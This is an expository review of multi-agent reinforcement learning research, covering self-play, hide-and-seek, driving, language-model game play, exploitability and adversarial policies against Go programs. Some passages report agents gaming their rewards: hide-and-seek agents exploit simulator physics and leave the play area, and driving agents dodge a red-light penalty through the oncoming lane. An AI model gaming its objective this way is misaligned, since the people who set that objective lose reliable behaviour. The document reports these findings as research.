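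IPPO and MAPPO received a reward of 1 for victory and nothing otherwise. Over five battles, the goal-reaching agents' best average win rates were between 84 and 100 per cent. IPPO never won, and MAPPO won only on the smallest map, where its win rate averaged 36 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 points. With five seeds, those figures suggest that about two runs learned to win most battles and the others never won. MAPPO's advantage over IPPO may therefore have depended on finding a first victory by chance.

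Nimonkar and colleagues tracked one team of two ranged and three close-combat units during training. At first the units ran away until they hit the edge of the map. They later learned to stand still and shoot, and by 2 million steps they had tried several strategies without a win. Kiting and focus fire appeared at around 4 million steps, and by 8 million the two types of unit had developed different roles. These descriptions come from watching the policies play, so they give the order in which tactics appeared but not how often the units used them.

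The baselines received the same reward for victory, but the goal-reaching agents learned from much richer data. They had a description of success and could treat every outcome as an example of a goal. The method did even better on one map when the goal was a complete example of a winning state, so the choice of enemy health as the goal was not essential. More random exploration did not close the gap either, as MAPPO never won on that map with several kinds of added noise or an entropy bonus.

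In independent contrastive reinforcement learning, each goal-reaching agent acts on its own observations, but the critic learns from outcomes that describe the whole team, so the method is not fully independent. In SMACv2's randomised battles, MAPPO ended with a higher win rate than the goal-reaching agents in teams of five but did worse than them in teams of ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that random starting positions help PPO explore by exposing it to more varied situations.

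They also split control of single simulated robots among teams of agents, with one agent for each limb. On a four-legged robot, the team spent an average of 271 of 1,000 steps at the target, compared with 235 for one agent controlling the whole body. That difference was about as large as the variation between runs. On a two-legged running robot, the figure was about 902 steps for both approaches. On a humanoid, the team averaged only 3.4 steps and the single agent 0.2.

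## Skills learned by training against other learners

The StarCraft teams fought a scripted enemy that never improved, which limited what they could learn from beating it. An opponent that also learns removes that limit in principle, because whenever one side improves, the other faces a harder task. Agents rewarded only for winning can therefore learn to wrestle or to build a shelter. It is harder to establish how much of the skill comes from the opponent, because the most impressive results also involved carefully designed environments and huge amounts of training.

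### Why an equal opponent helps

Suppose an agent receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins with probability $p$. An accurate critic predicts a return of $2p-1$, so a win has an advantage of $2(1-p)$ and a loss has one of $-2p$. Ignoring discounting, the average size of the advantage is

$$p\cdot 2(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot 2p=4p(1-p)$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the variance of the result is 1 between equal players, but only 0.04 for an agent that wins one game in a hundred. An agent that always wins or always loses gets exactly the result its critic predicts, so it learns nothing from it.

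In self-play, the agent's probability of winning, $p$, stays near one half no matter how good the agent becomes. The opponent therefore acts as a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks that nobody has to design.

However, an even match does not guarantee progress. The players may cycle through the same strategies, as in matching pennies, or forget how to beat older opponents while they adapt to the newest one. If they have separate networks, one can become so much stronger that the other stops winning and has nothing to learn from. In a game where players must walk with a complicated body, they might not win at all until they can stand up.

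The game also has to contain something worth learning. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced an environment for large populations of agents, calls competition a "curriculum magnifier" rather than a curriculum in itself.

### Wrestlers, kickers and goalkeepers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built four two-player games in a physics simulator for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). The players were four-legged "ants" with 8 powered joints or humanoids with 17.

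- In Run to Goal, two players start face to face and race to opposite ends of the field.
- In You Shall Not Pass, one player tries to stop the other from getting across.
- In Sumo, each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring.
- In Kick and Defend, one player shoots a ball at a goal and the other defends it.

The winner usually received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. In Sumo, both players lost 1,000 points for a draw, so the game was not quite zero-sum and players gained nothing by stalling. The goalkeeper could earn 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing on its feet. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses to make the defending look more realistic, so the behaviours they rewarded cannot be counted as products of competition.

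Each agent learned with PPO from its own observations, without a centralised critic. Each round of training used 409,600 time steps, partly to average out the noise from the opponent.

To get the agents moving, the researchers gave them a movement reward $s_t$ at every step and gradually replaced it with the result of the game, $R$, which arrives at the final step $T$:

$$r_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

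The weight $\alpha$ fell to zero over the first 500 rounds, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend, which was typically 10 to 15 per cent of training. After that, the reward depended only on the result.

The humanoid wrestlers developed a stable stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Blockers in You Shall Not Pass raised an arm, and runners learned to duck under it. Kickers moved quickly left and right before shooting, apparently to fool the goalkeeper. Different seeds often led to different behaviour, and Bansal and colleagues did not count how often each behaviour occurred.

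Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of fading out the movement reward by training other agents that kept it throughout. In Sumo, a humanoid earned 5 points for each step it stayed upright, less some deductions, so about 200 steps of standing were worth as much as a win. Sumo agents that kept the reward learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and kickers that kept it learned to carry the ball towards the goal. Agents trained with the fading reward clearly beat those that kept it. The movement reward was crucial early in training but distorted behaviour if it was never removed. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the opponent, because both groups trained against learners.

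The choice of opponent mattered too. When agents always faced the latest version of their opponent, one side gained an early lead and the other could not recover. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents at random from past versions. At round $v$, they chose a version between $\delta v$ and $v$, so that with $\delta=0.5$ an agent at round 4,000 would face opponents from rounds 2,000 to 4,000. They trained Sumo agents with four values of $\delta$ and matched them against each other. The table gives average results in per cent, and the remaining games were draws:

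| Opponents used in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only ($\delta=1$) | 25 | 53 | 34 | 41 |
| Latest fifth of history ($\delta=0.8$) | 40 | 40 | 36 | 42 |
| Latest half ($\delta=0.5$) | 63 | 17 | 36 | 41 |
| Whole history ($\delta=0$) | 35 | 54 | 50 | 32 |

A humanoid from early in training falls over within a few steps, so a learner gains little by practising against it. An untrained ant is still a fair opponent in a small ring, which may be why choosing opponents from the whole training history worked best for ants. The comparison seems to rest on one training run for each combination of setting and body, so the exact ranking of the settings may not be reliable.

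Old opponents from the same run offer only limited variety. Long training also produced agents that did well against their own opponent but poorly against opponents trained from other random seeds. Training three humanoid policies together, each against past and present versions of all three, produced a policy that beat the best of three trained separately. The same method made little difference for ants.

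Bansal and colleagues also exposed a humanoid trained in Sumo wrestling to wind, which it had not encountered in training. In the weakest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned to walk alone. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The Sumo humanoid had learned something about balance that it could use without an opponent. But wrestling, unlike walking, trains an agent to resist being pushed. A humanoid trained alone against random shoves would have been a fairer comparison, and might have done just as well.

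### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) trained teams of one to three hiders against one to three seekers. The play area had randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward. At each later step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the agents went through six stages:

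| New behaviour | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

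The order in which these skills emerged fits the idea of a curriculum well. Ramps were available from the start, but seekers had little use for them until the hiders had built shelters to climb into.

Seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker that climbed onto a box and grabbed it could therefore move the box with it. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. Agents also exploited other inaccuracies in the simulator, and some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes.

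Baker and colleagues tracked these changes by measuring how far agents moved objects and counting how many they locked. Reward would have been a misleading measure, because the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered how to stop box riding. Small teams often lacked the time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider and teams of three locked 36 per cent more, which Baker and colleagues take as evidence of a division of labour. On average, each hider in a team of three locked fewer than half as many boxes as a lone hider, though the limited supply of boxes may partly explain this.

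The six stages depended on the environment as well as on competition. In games between one hider and one seeker with seven boxes of fixed shape, all six still appeared as long as the walls were random. Without walls, only two appeared, and the hiders ran away using boxes as shields. The opponents were still learning, but there was less in the environment for them to discover, much as *Neural MMO* argues.

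The scale of training also mattered. In a separate measurement, the standard model took 132 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, to learn to lock the ramps. Training never converged with batches an eighth or a quarter of the standard size.

The method also departed from independent learning in an important way. Baker and colleagues used a centralised critic that saw the full state of the game. When they restricted the critic to what the agent itself could see, training never got past the use of ramps within the same computing budget. The main additions to plain PPO in the two studies were as follows:

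| Component | Bansal and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Own observations | Full state of the game |
| Networks | Separate for players with different roles | One for all agents |
| Opponents | Random past versions | Current policy |
| Help with exploration | Movement reward, faded out | None in the reward |
| Variation in the environment | Increased gradually | High from the start |

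Sharing one network shortened training in hide-and-seek but was not essential, since agents with separate networks also reached all six stages. The wrestling study is therefore the better evidence of what independent PPO can learn from an opponent, although its results still depended on the movement reward and the choice of opponents.

The skills were also hard to reuse. Baker and colleagues retrained hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had first learned to explore for its own sake. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, two involving navigation and locking boxes and one involving putting boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall.

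The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes learned it slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch. On the construction tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned skills in a tangled form that is hard to adapt. The shelters built in the game do not show that the agents had a general ability to build.

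In one variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in.

### Learning to drive among copies

Driving is a mixed setting because drivers have their own destinations but share an interest in avoiding crashes. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy with PPO in a simulator called Gigaflow. The same policy controlled all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world, and learned from all their experience. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs.

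The reward had nine terms, including terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. It specified much more of the desired behaviour than the hide-and-seek reward did, although the researchers call it minimalistic. They varied many of the reward weights at random, so some agents drove cautiously and others would run red lights. Each agent was given its own weights but not those of the others.

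Some skills needed a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes, and after 100 billion, all of them got through. Merging three streams of traffic around road closures took a trillion steps.

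The final policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any human data. On nuPlan, which uses scenes recorded from real traffic, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the previous best. When driving among copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. In that test, the researchers set every driver to be cautious and removed the noise from the vehicles' movements, so the figure is weak evidence of how safely it would drive among people.

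*TerraZero* (2026) gives the usual explanation for such results, that the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy and the interactions become harder. That makes sense for wrestling but is less convincing for driving, because competent drivers are usually easier to share a road with. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues deliberately added difficulty by having up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake suddenly for no reason.

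They also discarded about 80 per cent of the training samples because their estimated advantage was close to zero. Most of these samples came from ordinary, orderly driving. With a reduced computing budget, a version that kept them levelled off at a substantially lower score on one benchmark. Better traffic alone apparently did not provide enough difficult situations.

*DriveZero* (2026) tests more directly whether the other drivers need to learn. Using the same simulator and PPO objective, it compares a policy trained as the only learning car with policies trained in self-play, where the same network also drove up to ten other vehicles. Average performance was similar, and self-play had no consistent advantage even though its policies trained for twice as many updates. At least in this setup, varied traffic and a detailed reward seem to have been enough for a policy to learn to drive without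 other learners.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to follow Gigaflow's approach on a smaller scale, training PPO policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their stronger model trained on 57 years of driving. It scored 29 out of 100 on a set of routes in the CARLA simulator, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Across the benchmarks, it collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

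The driving policy's mistakes help to show which behaviour came from the reward and which came from training against other drivers. The reward penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the red-light violations inspected. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark's rules differed from those used in training.

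The driving agents received no reward for giving way at a side road. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one case. The agents had learned to negotiate with each other because collisions reduced their reward, but they had not learned the human rule about who goes first.

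Scale cannot account for the whole gap between the two systems. Sisask and colleagues used less experience, but also smaller networks and a different map. They could not explain why Gigaflow's cars so rarely ran red lights under a reward that seemed similar. However, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides other evidence that experience matters, reporting that performance improved in proportion to the amount of self-play.

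Agents do not necessarily learn human conventions from more self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving to keep the learned behaviour closer to people's.

### Language models that play each other

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to test whether simple games could improve general reasoning. The models played tic-tac-toe, a small negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. A single model played both sides of each game, writing out its reasoning before each move, and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

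Training used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, with clipping similar to PPO's. Instead of a critic, the researchers kept a running average of the result for each game and role, and subtracted it from the reward:

$$b_{G,i}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,i}+0.05\,R_i,\qquad A_{G,i}=R_i-b_{G,i}$$

Here $G$ is the game and $i$ the role. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the player who moves first wins 70 per cent of games and loses the rest. Its average result is 0.4, so a win has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss −1.4. For the second player, whose average is −0.4, a win has an advantage of 1.4 and a loss −0.6. A single average for both roles would stay near zero, since their rewards always cancel out, and the first player's moves would look good simply because of its position.

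As in other cases, self-play with a plain learning rule was not enough. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates.

With the correction, training on all three games raised scores on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks. The researchers compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The average scores, in per cent, were:

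| Model | Before training | Imitating winning games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues also ran the control that the wrestling and hide-and-seek studies lacked, replacing the learning opponent with a fixed one while keeping the games and the reward the same. Training collapsed against an opponent that played random moves. Training against either of two fixed language models helped at first, but the gains levelled off and were smaller on the benchmarks than those from self-play. This is fairly direct evidence that the opponent's improvement contributed to the gains from self-play.

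They also point to win rates, which are less informative. Against one of the fixed models, the trained model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent. They interpret this as learning to exploit that opponent, but real improvement would also raise the win rate. In self-play, the model won 51 to 52 per cent of games against a slightly older version of itself, which would also happen if it had stopped improving.

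The reasoning gains may depend as much on the models' earlier training as on the games. The three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. Before self-play, the smallest model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against a stronger language model than a player that moved at random did, so some of its early progress probably came from learning to give usable answers. A separate instruction-tuned model without self-play training won 57.6 per cent of its matches across six games, close to the 59.5 per cent that the smallest model won after self-play on all three training games. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's benchmark average to 43.4, about a point below its average after self-play on all three.

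## How easily the learned strategies can be beaten

An agent trained by self-play has met only opponents from its own training run. Even if it beats them, a strategy that never came up in training may still defeat it every time. The humanoid wrestlers showed signs of this when they did worse against opponents from other runs. A stricter test is to freeze the agent's policy and look for the opponent that does best against it. A computer can find that opponent exactly in a small game, but in a large one researchers can only train challengers and record how often they win.

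### Measuring exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's expected return, which is also player 2's expected loss. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of policies as

$$\text{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

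The first term is the highest return an opponent can get in player 1's seat against $\pi_2$. The second is the lowest return an opponent in player 2's seat can force on $\pi_1$. The formula gives the average return of a worst-case opponent that plays half its games in each seat, and it equals zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss −1, two players who always choose rock have an exploitability of $(1-(-1))/2=1$, the highest possible, because an opponent that chooses paper beats either of them. If both players instead choose each move a third of the time, every reply wins, draws and loses equally often, so the exploitability is $(0-0)/2=0$. Both pairs have the same average self-play score of zero.

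Any policy that always makes the same choice has an exploitability of 1 in this game. DQN has this problem because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random moves. Even if 5 per cent of its moves are random, its exploitability is 0.95. Better value estimates would not help, since all three moves have the same value at the equilibrium and DQN would still pick one of them. This problem arises in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. In chess, where players take turns and see the whole board, a deterministic policy can be optimal.

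PPO outputs action probabilities, so it can represent a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Plain policy-gradient learners tend to circle around such an equilibrium, as in matching pennies, but an entropy bonus can shrink the cycles by pulling each player towards equal probabilities.

Because the bonus also softens the equilibrium, some exploitability remains, as *NashDreamer* (2026) notes of a method with a fixed pull of this kind. In a one-shot game the remaining error is easy to bound. Each policy maximises its expected reward plus $\eta$ times its entropy, so a player that switches policy can gain at most $\eta$ times the entropy it gives up. The entropy of a choice among $n$ actions is at most $\ln n$, which gives

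$$\text{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)\le\eta\ln n$$

With three actions and $\eta=0.05$, the limit is about 0.055. In longer games, errors at successive decisions can add up. Researchers can reduce them by lowering $\eta$ during training, or by pulling the policy towards a recent version of itself instead of towards equal probabilities.

### A game with a known solution

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) uses a game in which mathematicians had already worked out the best move in every position. An attacker tries to move at least one piece up to level $K$ of a board. On each turn the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. The defender wins by destroying all the pieces.

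The solution gives each piece at level $i$ a value of $2^{-(K-i)}$, which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses sets at random. With $n_i$ pieces at level $i$, the position has the potential

$$\phi(S)=\sum_{i=0}^{K}n_i\,2^{-(K-i)}$$

If $\phi(S)$ is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential. The surviving set has at most half the total potential, and moving up a level doubles it, so the total never rises. A piece at level $K$ would have a potential of 1 by itself, so no piece can reach that level. If $\phi(S)$ is 1 or more, the attacker can always win.

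On a board with $K=3$, two pieces on level 1 and three on level 0, the potential is $2\times\tfrac14+3\times\tfrac18=0.875$, so the defender should win. If the attacker separates the pieces by level, a defender that destroys the three lower pieces because there are more of them leaves two pieces on level 2 with a combined value of 1. The attacker then puts one in each set, and the survivor reaches the top. If the defender destroys the pair instead, the potential is 0.75 and the defender can still win.

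Raghu and colleagues trained defenders with DQN, PPO and A2C. They made the game harder by starting it closer to a potential of 1, which leaves less room for error, or by adding levels, which makes games longer and rewards rarer. All three algorithms did worse as difficulty increased. DQN was the most stable and A2C was generally the worst. DQN cannot randomise its actions, but this did no harm because the defender sees both sets before choosing and has a deterministic optimal policy.

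Defenders trained against an optimal attacker did much worse against a weaker attacker that divided the pieces unevenly. An optimal attacker keeps the sets as equal as possible, so the defenders had probably seen few uneven splits. Some even preferred to destroy an empty set rather than one containing a piece. Defenders that trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the weaker attacker, although they had never faced it.

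Raghu and colleagues also trained one DQN to play both sides by judging which of two sets had the higher potential. This self-play defender clearly outperformed defenders trained against a programmed attacker. The comparison favours self-play somewhat, because the self-play attacker used the network's judgements in a search procedure taken from the game's mathematical solution. Training against a learning opponent did not always help. With 15 levels and a starting potential of 1.1, an attacker that learned alongside a defender lost a game it could have won, while a PPO attacker trained against the optimal defender succeeded.

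Because the game's solution is known, the researchers could also count mistakes. They trained another network on the positions that a reinforcement-learning defender had met, using the correct moves as labels. This network chose the correct move more often than the original defender, but it made more mistakes that turned a won position into a lost one, and it won fewer games. The share of correct moves is therefore a poor guide to how easily an agent loses.

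### PPO against specialised methods

The defender in that game could see everything relevant to its choice. When players have hidden information, many researchers believed that ordinary self-play was unsound and developed deep-learning versions of algorithms from game theory. These fall into three main families:

- Fictitious play trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies. NFSP is the standard deep version.
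- Double oracle trains a best response to an equilibrium mixture of earlier policies. PSRO belongs to this family.
- Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) shifts each decision towards actions that would have done better in the past. ESCHER is a deep version.

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had looked weak in earlier comparisons because nobody had tuned it properly. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method very similar to PPO, had already performed well with an unusually strong entropy bonus. They therefore tested the hypothesis that well-tuned generic policy-gradient methods are at least as good as the three specialised families.

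The test required games that were large enough to challenge a neural network but small enough for exact exploitability calculations. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that could do the calculation in under two minutes for five games:

| Game | Hidden information | States | Information states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Opponent's dice | 236 million | 15.7 million |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Opponent's moves | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million |
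| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Opponent's moves | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million |
| Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | Opponent's moves | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | Opponent's moves | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million |

An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far. Leduc poker, the usual test game in this field, has only 936 of them. In the abrupt versions, a player that tries to move to an occupied cell loses its turn instead of trying again.

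The seven algorithms were NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, PPO, PPG (a variant of PPO), MMD, and R-NaD (a less standard policy-gradient method used for the board game Stratego). To tune them, the researchers tested 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each of the five games, with three seeds per combination, or $5\times7\times50\times3=5{,}250$ runs. For each algorithm and game, they then retrained the five combinations with the lowest exploitability on ten new seeds, which added $5\times7\times5\times10=1{,}750$ runs. The new seeds prevented lucky tuning runs from inflating the final results. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

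None of the specialised methods outperformed PPO, PPG and MMD, which performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched them in a few cases. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO occasionally found an equilibrium in Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic winning strategy, but its median exploitability across the tuning settings was between 0.99 and 1 in all four board games. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

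The policy-gradient agents were still far from perfect. In a check on their software, the researchers estimated MMD's exploitability at about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Without draws, an exploitability of 0.20 means a worst-case opponent would win 60 per cent of its games. A version of CFR that stores the whole strategy as a table reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games.

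The entropy bonus made a large difference. Weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with default settings could easily have concluded that it does not work in games with hidden information.

Rudolph and colleagues do not consider the hypothesis proved. Four of their five games resemble one another, and they tested only one representative of each specialised family, although PSRO in particular has many variants. More training or settings outside the search range might also have helped the losing methods, though PSRO's exploitability rose when the researchers gave it up to 20 times as much training for each new policy. The starting settings were not quite equal either, since the policy-gradient methods began with an entropy weight already known to work in such games, while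 NFSP began with settings for the much smaller Leduc poker.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Other comparisons broadly agree. *NashPG* (2025) found that its own regularised policy-gradient method matched or beat other methods that learn from play, and that NFSP and PSRO often converged more slowly. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compared algorithms on a small takeover auction with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, and PPO was competitive, but its results varied between seeds. NFSP's exploitability fell only from 1.83 to 1.16 (payoffs in this auction can exceed 1).

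However, the auction study scored an average of the policies from late in training, whereas Rudolph and colleagues scored the final policy. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) uses the same kind of average because the final policy keeps circling the equilibrium. The auction result is therefore weaker support for simply saving PPO's network at the end of a run.

Fan and Farina (2026) identified a source of noise in PPO that matters more in these games, in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies secretly chooses heads, and player 2 then chooses at random. Heads has an expected value of zero, but with $\lambda=1$ PPO estimates its advantage as +1 or −1, depending on player 2's choice. A perfect critic would not remove this noise. When an agent learns alone, this noise usually fades as its policy becomes more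 certain, but here the players must keep randomising their choices.

Their version of PPO uses a centralised critic to average over the later player's possible actions. Its exploitability was more than 15 per cent lower than that of every tuned baseline, including independent PPO, on three of the five games. It also narrowly beat Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, by $33\pm19$ thousandths of a big blind per hand. Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute in that game, and a strategy that beats one opponent may still lose heavily to another.

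The entropy bonus works poorly when most actions are useless. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) modified a biased version of rock-paper-scissors so that players had to walk across a grid to the square for their chosen move, and forfeited if they did not arrive in time. A strong bonus made agents wander and forfeit. By the time it had faded enough for them to reach the squares, it was too weak to keep them mixing moves, and they settled on playing mostly one move.

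EMAgnet instead pulls the policy towards a network whose weights are a running average of the policy's earlier weights. Once the agent has learned not to forfeit, the pull towards forfeiting gradually disappears. In the grid game, EMAgnet converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with a steadily fading bonus learned almost nothing for about 7 million.

Results from poker are less favourable to the generic methods. In *BluffJAX* (2026), a combination of PPO and NFSP usually failed to break even in two-player Texas hold'em against ReBeL, which combines learning with search, despite training on twice as many samples. However, this experiment tested PPO inside fictitious play, not the tuned self-play that Rudolph and colleagues recommend.

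### Weak opponents that beat strong agents

In larger games, opponents can defeat apparently strong agents without being good players themselves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested the humanoids from Bansal's wrestling and football games. In You Shall Not Pass, their adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner usually fell over without being touched.

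To find out why, they also tested a runner that could not see where its opponent was. The table shows how often the blocker won, in per cent:

| Blocker | Normal runner | Runner that cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47 | 78 |
| Adversarial | 86 | 1 |

Seeing its opponent helped the runner against a normal blocker, but the runner did far better against the adversarial blocker when it could not see it. The adversarial blocker must therefore have won through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of the time.

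The effect was weaker in Sumo, where a player loses if it falls. One adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and its opponent fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other wrestlers, the adversaries won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than normal opponents did. Four-legged ants, whose positions take fewer numbers to describe, were also harder to confuse.

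Further training protected the runner against the particular blocker it had faced, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. But Gleave and colleagues then found new blockers that beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. The new blockers tripped the runner instead of confusing it, a weakness the training had not removed.

The humanoids might have failed because they were not very skilled by human standards. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) ruled out that explanation for Go. The paper's adversary beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97 per cent of games with KataGo running at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. It won by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, a danger people quickly learn to recognise.

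More search did not remove the weakness. The adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The same strategy also worked against other Go programs. KataGo learns by self-play guided by tree search, not by PPO or DQN, so these results are better evidence about self-play than about any particular update rule.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had added examples of the dangerous positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves trained a version through nine rounds against successive adversaries, and built another Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then tested each against newly trained adversaries:

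| Repair | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous positions added to training | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds, the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The first two repairs gave good protection against the adversaries used in training, and a new adversary did not always win when the program searched more deeply. But most of the new adversaries still won with variations on the ring, which suggests that the programs had learned to handle particular examples rather than the general danger. Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the opponent has the same blind spot and never exploits it.

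### Why small and large games give different results

In small games, PPO was less exploitable than NFSP or PSRO, but an ideal opponent could still beat it. The adversaries in Go and wrestling exposed large weaknesses, but there may be worse ones, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If a search finds no winning opponent, a better search might still find one.

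Agents also learn a smaller share of a larger game from their own play. Rudolph's agents trained for 10 million steps on games with 6 to 27 million information states, so they encountered a fair amount of what a hostile opponent could bring about. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, and self-play visits a tiny fraction of them, mostly positions that arise when both sides play in a similar way. An adversary can steer the game into other positions, where the network has to rely on generalisation, which failed badly for ring-shaped groups.

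Small games also let Rudolph and colleagues choose their settings by exact exploitability. In Go or simulated wrestling, nobody can calculate exact exploitability, so developers usually select agents by how often they beat other agents, which can favour the wrong ones.

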